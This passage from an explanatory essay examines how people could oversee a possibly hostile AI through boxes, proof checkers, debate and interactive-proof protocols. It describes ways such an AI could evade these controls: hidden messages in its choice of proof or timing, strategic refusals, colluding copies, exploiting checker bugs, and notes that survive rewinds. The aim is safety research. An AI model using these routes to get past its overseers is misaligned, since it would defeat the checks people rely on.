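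They acknowledge that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of getting a system to reveal everything it knows. The guarantee also does not cover honest mistakes caused by missing data. If nothing in the data suggests that the pipe lining eventually turns poisonous, a predictor with no reason to mislead may still tell the water company that the lining is safe.

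## A box that releases only checked proofs

Missing data is much less of a problem in mathematics, because a complete proof contains everything needed to check it. A program can check the proof regardless of the author's intentions. One proposed box therefore accepts only proofs from the AI and releases only the program's verdict.

### The provability oracle

The proposal comes at the end of a dialogue between two invented characters, Alice and Bob. Alice keeps suggesting safer ways to use a superintelligence that may be hostile, and Bob keeps finding faults in them. She seals the AI in a chamber on the Moon with only a radio link for its answers, and Bob worries that it could alter the radio waves through the currents in its transistors. She limits each answer to a few bits, and he raises the problem of timing. She fixes the timing and suggests asking the AI which of two policies would better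 deal with the danger from AI. Bob replies that a hostile AI could use its answer to steer the future towards another hostile AI.

Alice then proposes a Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle, named after the standard axioms of set theory. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from those axioms. A checking program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't, and then thermite destroys the checker. Bob agrees that the complete system "might actually work" but says it is now useless.

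Alice's last two designs both release very little information. But when the AI compares two policies, it chooses the answer. When it works on a theorem, the checker outputs 1 only if the AI supplies a valid proof, so people can believe a 1 even if the AI is hostile.

Alice protests that they could ask about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture with consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. Bob asks how that would save the world. He says AI risk researchers spend most of their effort working out which theorems they want, so the box might advance their field by a week or a month. Alice suggests letting the AI propose theorems as well. Bob objects that it could then hide a trick in a proposed design for future AI, and the box would again have a rich output channel.

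### Certificates

The number 8,051 is composite, which means it is a product of smaller whole numbers. Someone who tries the primes in order will fail 22 times before reaching the factor 83, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm that 8,051 is composite with one multiplication. The pair is a certificate, which is evidence that makes a claim quick to check, however hard the evidence was to find.

Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions that have certificates of this kind. A type of question belongs to NP if there is a checking program V that satisfies two conditions for every input x:

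- If the answer is yes, V accepts x together with some certificate w.
- If the answer is no, V rejects x together with every possible w.

The length of w and the running time of V must both stay below some fixed power of the length of x, such as its square or cube. The questions "Is this number composite?" and "Does this statement have a proof of at most n symbols?" both belong to NP, the second provided that the number n is added to the length of the question.

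The second condition, soundness, protects people from a hostile AI. "Every possible w" includes whatever a superintelligence would write, so the AI's intelligence makes no difference. The overseers' ignorance makes no difference either. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule, such as the rule that allows B after A and "if A then B". The checker only compares symbols, so a person who has never heard of prime numbers can use it to confirm a theorem about them. Premise 4, that overseers cannot tell true from false on unfamiliar matters, therefore fails for any claim that comes with a formal proof.

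The definition requires a certificate for a yes but not for a no. If somebody fails to supply factors of a large number, the number may be prime, or that person may be unable or unwilling to find them. Some claims seem to have no short certificate, and checking those may take several rounds of questions.

### Asking for the first valid proof

Mathematicians usually want to read a proof, not just know that it exists, but even a valid proof can be dangerous to read. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (Christiano, 2010) compares a boxed AI to a genie in a bottle who wants to destroy humanity and whose messages must pass through a filter. The genie's proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be correct and still contain a coded threat that tricks people into giving the genie more influence.

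The AI can send such messages because it can choose among valid proofs. To factor 8,051, it could write 83 × 97 or 97 × 83, and that choice carries one bit. A long proof offers far more choices, such as the names of the variables and the order of the steps. An AI that can choose among 2^k valid proofs can send a message of k bits.

Overseers can remove the AI's choice among valid certificates by asking for the first one in a fixed order. For factors, they could require the smaller one first. For proofs, they could require the shortest, with ties broken alphabetically. Only one proof then qualifies, so a hostile AI that obeys has to give the same proof as a friendly one.

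The checker can confirm that a proof is valid but not that it comes first. Christiano proposes building the certificate from a series of one-bit answers. Suppose the overseers want a two-digit factor of 8,051. They ask for one that begins with 1, then one that begins with 2, and so on. Each time, the AI may give a factor to the filter, which checks it and tells the overseers only yes or no. The first yes comes at 8. They then ask about 80, 81, 82 and 83, and the filter reports yes at 83. After twelve questions, they have a factor that the AI did not choose.

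The same method works for a proof written in binary and takes about two questions per digit. A 100-digit proof would take around 200 questions, whereas a program searching without help might have to check 2^100 candidates. Christiano also sketches a faster method that adds random requirements until only one proof satisfies them all. It would need about 80 questions for a proof of length one trillion.

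### Refusals and timing

This procedure assumes that the AI supplies a certificate whenever it can. Suppose the AI would rather the overseers received 97 than 83. It withholds 83 when they ask for a factor beginning with 8, then supplies 97 when they ask for one beginning with 9. The filter has reported nothing false, but the overseers now wrongly believe that 97 is the smallest two-digit factor.

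The overseers could ask for a proof that no earlier certificate exists, which is easy for 8,051 but hopeless for most theorems. In the comments on his post, Christiano guessed that a hundred clever people could prove the Riemann hypothesis in a hundred years, but he very much doubted they could show they had found the shortest proof.

Christiano relied on incentives instead. A new AI answers each question, and the overseers reward it if the filter outputs yes and destroy it otherwise. If each AI cares about its own reward above everything else, it never withholds a certificate. Commenters objected that the AIs could act as a group, with some accepting destruction so that the final proof carries a message that benefits the rest. Christiano defended the scheme at first but later added a note to the post saying it "doesn't work at all". The flaw is the assumption about what the AIs want, which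 also limits the counterfactual oracle. The AIs still cannot make the filter accept an invalid proof, whatever they want.

Without reliable incentives for the AI, overseers can conclude from a "no" only that it supplied no valid proof. If they take the "no" as evidence that the theorem is false, a hostile AI can mislead them by staying silent. The AI can also send a message through its refusals. If it is able to prove 100 theorems, it could send 100 bits by choosing which ones to prove, so Alice's guarantee is strongest for a single theorem. No checker can make the AI help, and if the AI always refuses, the box is safe but useless.

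Timing is easier to control. If people could see when an answer arrived, to the second, within a ten-minute period, the AI could convey about nine bits by choosing among 600 moments. Christiano's filter accepts messages only during the first ten minutes and always reports at exactly ten minutes, so the AI's speed affects nothing the overseers see.

### An encrypted box

A computer also gives off heat and radio waves, which an AI might use to send signals. *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposed handling these leaks with homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to work on encrypted data without decrypting it.

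1. The operators encrypt the AI's program with a public key and keep the matching secret key well away from it.
2. A computer runs the encrypted program. The AI's thoughts and output remain encrypted throughout.
3. The operators delete the AI and run the checker on its encrypted output, which produces one encrypted bit.
4. They decrypt that bit to learn whether the output passed the check.

The encryption is secure if nobody without the secret key can efficiently tell one encrypted message from another. If running the AI had an effect on the world that a computer could detect, somebody could use that effect to tell the encrypted AI from an encrypted harmless program, which would break the encryption. So if the encryption is secure, the operators do not have to imagine every possible escape route.

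Unlike the soundness of a proof checker, this guarantee depends on the encryption being secure. That requires a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points, to be too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. Cryptographers believe the problem is that hard but have not proved it, and a superintelligence might find a fast method. Christiano also warned that calculations with the secret key could leak it through radiation, and that the encryption methods known in 2010 were very inefficient.

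Christiano's original plan was for the checker to confirm that the AI had written a safe successor. The first person to reply to his post thought it very unlikely that people would learn to check a finished AI built by a hostile designer before they could build a safe one themselves. Christiano accepted that this test was the scheme's weak point. A theorem of arithmetic is much easier to state exactly than the requirement that an AI be safe.

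### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Bob's judgment that such a box is useless was hard to test until AIs could prove theorems that mathematicians badly wanted. Several AIs did so in 2026. Most of the proofs were written in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs that a small program, the kernel, checks.

Two of the results confirmed theorems that mathematicians already accepted. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, after spending a year repairing a gap that a reviewer had found in an earlier version. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked version, which its AI, Claude, wrote in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and proves 29,500 intermediate theorems. In October the company Axiom Math announced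 a checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long.

The other two results were new. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up". As Scientific American explained, this means the equations give an infinite speed at some point, which cannot happen in nature. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, 17 million lines of Lean that he had produced with Claude. The next day *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities of Lean and its main shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that both the statement and the proof are correct.

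Alice's example has therefore come true, and the proof is valuable to mathematicians. Many published theorems begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and a single trustworthy bit would have been enough to remove that condition. People already had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and wanted to be sure of it, so one bit would have provided most of the benefit. These results refute Bob's verdict by a mathematician's standard of usefulness, but they don't show how a proof would save the world.

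One bit would also have withheld the understanding a proof can give, which many mathematicians value most. Wiles's proof made great progress on a much broader conjecture, which others completed within a few years. Alpöge released no readable paper, and *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) observes that the checks establish the result without explaining it. STOC 2027, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, asks for a video in which an author explains the work. One reason, according to its programme committee, is that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

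This lack of understanding makes the Riemann proof such good evidence in assessing the argument from misinformation. The community accepted the proof within a day, with good reason, before anyone could have followed it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results checked in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". The same is true of most people who hear the news, but the authority is a program that anyone with a large enough computer can run again. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) provides the whole proof in a form ready for checking. It takes up about 62 gigabytes, and the fastest checker finished in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

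None of these AI systems worked inside a one-bit box. Their developers received millions of lines of text and code, and Alpöge worked with Claude directly. Mathematicians will probably spend years extracting ideas from the Riemann proof, which gives its author a far wider output channel than Alice would have allowed. Checking a Lean proof can also be risky, because compiling the file runs programs that the AI wrote. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, put Anthropic's Fermat files in a sandbox because AI-written code could in theory delete everything on his machine. For the Riemann proof, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the final checks on an exported file that contained no runnable code. The results of 2026 are therefore a good test of proof checking and its usefulness, but they do not test whether a box would contain an AI.

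### Faulty checkers and extra axioms

The soundness of a proof checker is a mathematical property, but people have to rely on actual software. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with the help of AI. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. The proof checker Lean accepted the disproof, which was false. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces the mistake to a missing check in Lean's kernel. An independent checker, nanoda, did make that check, but a version one week out of date accepted the proof because of a different bug.

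Lawrence Paulson, a veteran of the field, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura, who created Lean, still thinks independent checkers are worthwhile, because getting an error past both programs took two unrelated bugs, one of which nanoda's developer had already fixed. De Moura has the better argument about how to protect a result, but Paulson is right that an independent checker had not helped in the one case that mattered.

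Lean's developers responded by proving that a checker called con-leche never accepts a contradiction, assuming that set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). The compiler that turns con-leche into a program could still contain a bug, so the developers also translated con-leche into a second programming language with a different compiler. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

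Claude wrote con-leche and the proof of its correctness under close human supervision, and the official Lean kernel checked that proof. So AIs from the same family helped write both the Riemann proof and one of the programs that approved it. If a hostile AI knew of a bug in the official kernel, it might use that bug twice, first to make a faulty checker look correct and then in the proof that the faulty checker would accept. This would be very difficult, because the AI would also have to get past the checkers that other people had written, including nanoda. Breitner, who supervised the work, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to.

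That is reassuring about current AI systems, but a misaligned AI would have a reason to look for such bugs. De Moura writes that AI agents are already very good at finding them. As with flaws in a containment layer, a more capable AI is more likely to find one.

An author can also get a false theorem past a correctly working checker by assuming something extra. The simplest way is to add the theorem itself as an axiom, after which the proof takes one line. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a subtler case. Lean can evaluate an expression by its own logical rules or by running compiled code, and the two methods disagreed on one obscure text function. For a tiny piece of text at an enormous position, the logical rules gave an empty piece and the compiled code gave the entire text. The company combined the two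 results to derive a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem took only a few more lines.

This trick required an extra axiom, that compiled code gives the right results. A Lean user can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including the extra one. The real proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis use only Lean's three standard axioms. Overseers can therefore defend completely against added axioms by reading the list or having a program compare it with the permitted one.

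### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people usually want to know about an informal one. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it covers all the natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would do no harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake is dangerous when it makes the formal statement easier to prove than the one people had in mind.

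Such gaps are common even when nobody intends to deceive. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 of those, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but someone who heard only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covered the main theorem.

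The size of the gap depends on how much a person must read to understand the statement. The Riemann hypothesis takes two lines in Lean, and its definitions come from Mathlib, where experts had examined them before Alpöge's proof existed. Two separate programs confirmed that his 17 million lines prove exactly that statement. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to check. Axiom's file for it draws on more than 250,000 lines of an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain definitions that affect what the theorem means. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional groups in the classification.

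He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is a good argument if the mistakes are honest, since one wrong definition would probably make the classification false and therefore unprovable. But if a hostile AI had written the definitions, it could have chosen wrong ones that made the theorem easy to prove, so the argument would be poor. Alice avoids this problem by having people write the theorem in advance. Her method works best for short statements built from familiar definitions.

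The Navier–Stokes result shows how people can misread even a carefully written statement. The equations describe how a fluid's speed changes under pressure, friction and an outside force f, such as stirring. Two of the statements in the official description of the prize problem are:

- **Without a force:** for every smooth starting flow, with f = 0, the flow remains smooth forever.
- **With a force:** for some smooth starting flow and some smooth f, the flow does not remain smooth forever.

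The prize rules accept a proof of either one. Both could be true, since a fluid might behave well when left alone and still blow up when something stirs it in exactly the right way. OpenAI proved the second statement in September, and *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the result as "forced blowup". But someone who heard only that a computer had checked a proof of blowup could easily have concluded that the first statement was false. That turned out to be right, because in November Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blowup with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao reported. But the September proof had given no reason to believe it.

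Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written proof, so the checked version gives no assurance that the written argument is correct. The mismatch matters to anyone who wants to learn from the written proof, but the Lean theorem can be true even if the written proof explains it badly. They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns the general case, so people can still check one short statement very carefully.

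### Proofs about the physical world

Bob would be more impressed by a box that could prove a pipe lining safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a general plan for such guarantees, with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how an AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI satisfies the specification within the model. The guarantee may be probabilistic. For example, a proof might establish that the chance of breaking specification S in world model M is at most one in a million.

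For the water company, S could limit how much of each known poison may enter the water over fifty years, and M would describe the chemistry of the pipes. The AI would design a lining and supply a proof that the lining meets S in M. The engineers could check the proof without understanding it, as mathematicians did with the Riemann hypothesis. But the proof applies to the actual pipes only if M describes them well enough. If M leaves out a slow reaction between the lining and the chlorine in the water, the lining can poison people even though the proof is valid.

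Andrew Dickson (2024) makes this criticism in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules from which a proof about a real system could start, and that nobody can measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He expects people to get, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. The verified software layer that limits an AI agent's actions largely avoids this problem because its designers need to model little more than their own program.

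Dalrymple and his co-authors do not require a perfect model. A model can allow for uncertainty, for example by covering a range of possible reaction speeds, and the proof must then hold across the whole range. Engineers use safety margins for bridges in much the same way. Using a range works well for quantities people know they are unsure about, but it doesn't help with a reaction nobody has thought of, because no range in the model includes it.

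The company could ask the AI to write the model, since the AI may know more chemistry than the engineers. The engineers would then have to judge thousands of claims without a proof checker, and a hostile AI could leave out the one reaction that matters. If the engineers write the model themselves, it can include only what they know. A tenth-century goldsmith could have listed every known metal and its density, and proved from the list that a bar as dense as gold must be gold. Any checker would have accepted the proof, but a swindler could still have fooled him with a gilded bar of tungsten, which was not on his list.

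## Debate and interactive proof before a weak judge

An overseer who can question the AI, rather than only check a finished proof, can verify many claims that seem to have no short proof, provided the AI cannot predict the questions.

Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a stranger says that one is red and the other green. The man hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the stranger whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, the stranger can be right every time. If they are the same in every way, the stranger can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, the man has very good reason to believe that the stranger can tell the balls apart, though he cannot do so himself. He still doesn't know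 that they differ in colour, because the stranger could be relying on a scratch on one of them.

### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists call a conversation like this an interactive proof. The verifier has limited time and can toss coins, while the prover may have unlimited computing power. The conversation must have two properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
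- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with a small probability.

As with a certificate, the prover's intelligence makes no difference to soundness.

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that a fast verifier can settle by questioning a prover in this way. PSPACE is the class that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomically long time. Here "fast" and "reasonable" mean that the time or memory is limited by a fixed power of the question's length. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. The verifier doesn't have time to work through all the possible games, but it can still check the prover's answer.

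The proof builds on a way to check a very long sum without adding it up. For example, the formula g(x, y) = x + y + xy has the values 0, 1, 1 and 3 when x and y are each 0 or 1, and these values add up to 5. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that they add up to 6.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, leaving x as a variable. The true answer is 3x + 1. Setting x to 0 and then to 1 gives 1 + 4 = 5, so the prover must lie again to reach 6, for example by answering 4x + 1.
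2. The verifier picks a random value for x from a million numbers, say 7. The prover's answer gives 29, but the truth is 22. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the lie had at most one chance in a million of matching the truth.
3. The prover must now defend the claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 29. The verifier asks for g(7, y), leaving y as a variable. The true answer, 8y + 7, gives a total of 22, so the prover must lie once more.
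4. The verifier picks a random value for y, works out g(7, y) from the formula, and compares it with the prover's answer. The lie survives only if the two lines happen to cross there.

The verifier accepts a false total at most twice in a million attempts. The method is unnecessary for four terms, but with 100 variables there are 2^100 terms, and the verifier still needs only 100 rounds and one calculation with the formula. For formulas as simple as this one, the verifier would then accept a false total at most 100 times in a million.

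The last step requires a formula for g, because the verifier has to calculate its value at numbers like 7 even though the original question involved only zeros and ones. Nobody has a formula for human judgment. A person can say whether a contract clause is fair when each fact about it is true or false, but not when one of the facts is "7". Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, treat human judgment as a black box that answers questions without revealing how, and point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult one. The obstacle, as Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) describe it in *How to Avoid Debate*, is that if a conclusion depends on every one of many separate judgments, the verifier has to check them all.

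### Two AIs and one judge

A second AI can help a weak judge by finding the question the judge most needs to decide. Debate is a proposal for scalable oversight, meaning methods that let a weaker overseer judge the work of a more capable AI. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggest training two AIs to argue against each other by answering the same question and taking turns making short statements. A human judge then picks as the winner the AI that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show where that is true.

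"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which one AI recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The judge might prefer Bali until the first AI points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, then change their mind again when the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of passports, because the debaters raise the issue. In the same way, an opponent could tell a house buyer about a flooded cellar that the estate agent left out.

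Debate can also save the judge a lot of work. Suppose an AI gives the water company a 1,024-step argument that a new pipe lining is safe. An engineer can judge any single step, and exactly one step is false. If the engineer checks one step at random, they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding the false one. To have a 95 percent chance, they would have to check 973 different steps.

Now suppose an opponent knows that step 700 is false. The AI must state what it has established by step 512. The opponent accepts this and disputes the second half. The AI then states what it has established by step 768, and the opponent disputes steps 513 to 768. Each exchange halves the disputed part, so after ten exchanges only step 700 remains, and the engineer judges only that step. An argument of a million steps would take about twenty exchanges.

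The AI cannot escape by making a false statement about the midpoint, because the first half would then contain a false step for the opponent to pursue. A dishonest opponent who attacks a sound argument also fails, because the repeated halving ends at a step that the engineer can see is true.

Irving and colleagues prove that debate with perfect play can settle any question in PSPACE, with a judge who could settle very few of them alone. Chen and colleagues note that this result, unlike IP = PSPACE, still holds when the judge is a black box. But the opponent needs perfect play to find the false step in an argument, and perfect play may require unlimited computing power.

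### A flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument whose conclusion both sides know is false, though neither can find the false step. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that its makers produced by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that such a number is composite without revealing its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and argues as follows:

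1. It has no prime factor smaller than some number X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

The opponent knows that at least one of these statements is false. But if it could always tell which half to attack, it could keep halving the range until only a factor was left, and so solve a notoriously hard problem.

The same difficulty removes the advantage of halving. If the opponent of the pipe lining knows that one of the 1,024 steps is false but not which one, they must guess which half contains it at each of the ten exchanges. Their chance of guessing correctly every time is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, the same as the engineer's chance of finding the false step by picking one at random.

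Barnes and Christiano give a general recipe for such arguments. The debater chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that this claim supports the answer, then defend the claim itself in the same way, using another claim. After many repetitions they are either defending something true or relying on a large number of false claims. The debater does not need to know which claims are false, so questioning the debater would not reveal which ones are.

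The judge cannot reject a long argument just because somebody suspects a flaw in it. An honest debater may also need a long argument, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it must contain an error. Checking a step rarely helps the judge distinguish the two cases, because the step will almost certainly be true even if the argument is dishonest.

Barnes and Christiano don't think RSA-2048 itself would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes, and the judge would then expect the flaw to stay hidden. They found the problem harder to avoid in their physics debates, where misleading arguments looked much like honest ones. They concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the conclusion were wrong, either because the argument is short enough or because many of its steps would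 have to be false.

This is a serious limit, since experts often have good reasons for their confidence but cannot turn them into a short argument for outsiders. It also makes the outcome of a debate depend on whether one AI can find what the other has hidden, and making both AIs more intelligent does not necessarily help.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded with doubly-efficient debate. The AI must write out its entire argument in steps that a person could judge. The opponent checks the steps and points to a false one, and the judge examines only that step. An obfuscated argument no longer works, because every step is visible and easy to check on its own.

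The honest side needs only an amount of computation that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and it wins even against a dishonest side with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument, though it could still be large. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of training an AI to write contracts, where a person would look at the same number of sentences whether the contract ran to ten pages or a thousand. The method also works when human judgments vary at random, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues have checked their main theorem for that case in the proof assistant Lean.

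Doubly-efficient debate depends on the assumption that the AI can write out its whole argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument that is short for an AI may be too long for it to produce in a form that people can judge. For example, an AI might recognise a dangerous chemical as quickly as a person recognises a face, but justifying that recognition to a layperson could take millions of steps, if the AI could do it at all. Doubly-efficient debate gives a strong guarantee for arguments that people could check with enough patience, but it gives up being able to handle an argument too long to write down by exploring only a small part of it.

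### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, recover that ability by changing who has to find the flaw. A prover divides its claim into a few smaller claims. The estimator, which argues against the prover, gives the probability that each is true, but does not have to say which is false. The prover must then choose a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one small enough for a person to judge. The prover's reward depends on how far off the estimator was, and is positive only if the prover named the right direction.

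Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 25 percent chance of being false. The part the prover chooses is probably true, in which case the estimate is off by only 25 percentage points. If the prover keeps dividing the chosen part in the same way, the error falls to about 6 points after two rounds and about 0.1 points after five. The prover gains very little because it can't locate the flaw either.

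The soundness theorem holds even when the argument is obfuscated. For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the average reward for dishonesty small without needing much more computing power than the prover. How much more depends on the number of parts the prover uses, because the bound includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts. That factor is 4,096 for four parts and about a billion for ten.

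An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument. An argument that divides a question into parts has stability ρ if, whenever each part's answer changes with probability at most ε, the main answer changes with probability at most ρ × ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. Errors in a quarter of those favourable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. A claim that needs both of its halves to be true has a ρ of 2, because an error in either half would make it false.

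The theorem guarantees an honest prover an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the prover divides the claim. For the 1,024-step argument, with ρ = 2 and ten halvings, this minimum is 1/2,048 of a point, while the final round is worth up to one point. An honest prover therefore has a very small advantage in long arguments where every step matters, and the estimator needs far more computing power to keep the reward for dishonesty below the honest prover's reward.

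The method may reject a true argument if the argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that instability makes the method less useful but not less safe, because an honest estimator can still win against a false argument. An overseer facing a hostile AI should prefer rejecting true arguments to accepting false ones, but it is again unclear how much useful output would survive.

The safety guarantee applies only to the average over many questions. A prover that lied about one question in a million would hardly lower its average reward, but a misaligned AI may need only one successful lie. The first version of the proof also defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and three of its authors found and fixed the mistake.

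### Spot checks with a single prover

Debate also assumes that one of the AIs will argue for the truth. Two AIs that both want to escape might agree on the same lie, just as two forecasters could. Chen and colleagues find the assumption of a truthful debater particularly worrying and show how a person can sometimes manage with a single untrusted AI.

The main method applies to robust tasks, which are tasks whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judgments change. Suppose a water company wants to know whether most of its 10,000 customer complaints are about the taste of the water. A person could classify any one complaint, but nobody has time to read them all. If the AI says that most are about taste when the true share is 40 percent, it must have misclassified more than 1,000 complaints.

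1. The AI fixes its complete list of classifications, so that it cannot change them later.
2. It proves that this list leads to its answer. For complaints this only requires counting, but for a more complicated task it takes an interactive proof.
3. A person checks a few randomly chosen entries.

Since more than a tenth of the entries are wrong, 20 checks have at least an 88 percent chance of finding an error, and 44 have at least a 99 percent chance. These chances would be about the same for ten million complaints if the AI still had to misclassify a tenth of them.

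The key assumption is that the result is robust to a few errors. If the true share were one complaint short of a majority, the AI would need to misclassify only a couple, and the spot checks would almost certainly miss them. Chen and colleagues argue that people should not rely on such fragile results anyway, because human judgments contain errors. This argument is persuasive for a survey of complaints, but less so for the safety of a lining, where one overlooked reaction can change the answer.

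Some versions of the method are sound against an AI with unlimited computing power. The more efficient ones use cryptography to stop the AI from changing its list, so they are sound only if the AI cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also have a method that consults the black box only once, but it works only if the box's answers follow a simple algebraic formula. They suggest that a database could meet this condition.

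### Rewinding the AI

Overseers can also restore an AI to an earlier state, which they can't do with a human witness. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) save a copy of the AI's state after it has worked out its answers. The verifier asks one question, restores the saved state, and asks another. The AI does not remember the earlier exchange, so it cannot adjust its new answer to fit it. This is like questioning identical witnesses in separate rooms. To stop debaters from changing what they meant by an ambiguous statement, Barnes and Christiano had similarly let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement.

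Guan and colleagues prove that, for robust tasks, even an AI with unlimited computing power has at most a one-in-three chance of making the verifier accept a false result. Repeating the procedure lowers that chance as far as anyone wants. The method uses no cryptography, which they present as an advantage now that AI is undermining assumptions about which problems are hard. In October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture of this kind, with a proof checked in Lean. Guan and colleagues cite this refutation and a further result that uses it to speed up an attack on a problem that some widely used encryption relies on.

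One test of the method used a small program in place of a human judge. The program guessed handwritten digits from six pixels of an image, and the largest task called it about 67 million times. The verifier needed about 76 calls to reduce the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion. The prover took around 60 times as long as carrying out the task alone. The extra time could be worthwhile if it saves human judgments, but the experiment involved no people.

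The guarantee holds only if the AI has no memory that survives the rewind. If it can leave itself a note in a file or on another computer, it can find out what the verifier has already asked. The method therefore also needs a box, and has the same weaknesses as the box.

Both single-prover methods also assume that the verifier has a complete description of the task. The water company knows how to classify complaints and only lacks the time, but its engineers may know of no procedure, however slow, for finding out whether a new lining will eventually turn poisonous. A tenth-century household could not have said how to evaluate the blueprint of an air conditioner either. Chen and colleagues list "verifying tasks that we don't know how to do" as an open problem. In a debate the AIs can suggest a procedure, but people must still be able to judge its steps.

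### When the judge is wrong about the small questions

All these methods reduce a large question to small ones and rely on people to answer the small ones correctly. Zhang and colleagues point out that formal work on debate and single provers defines the correct answer as the one human judges give. If the judge is wrong about a small question, the theorem still holds, but its conclusion is about what the judge believes rather than what is true.

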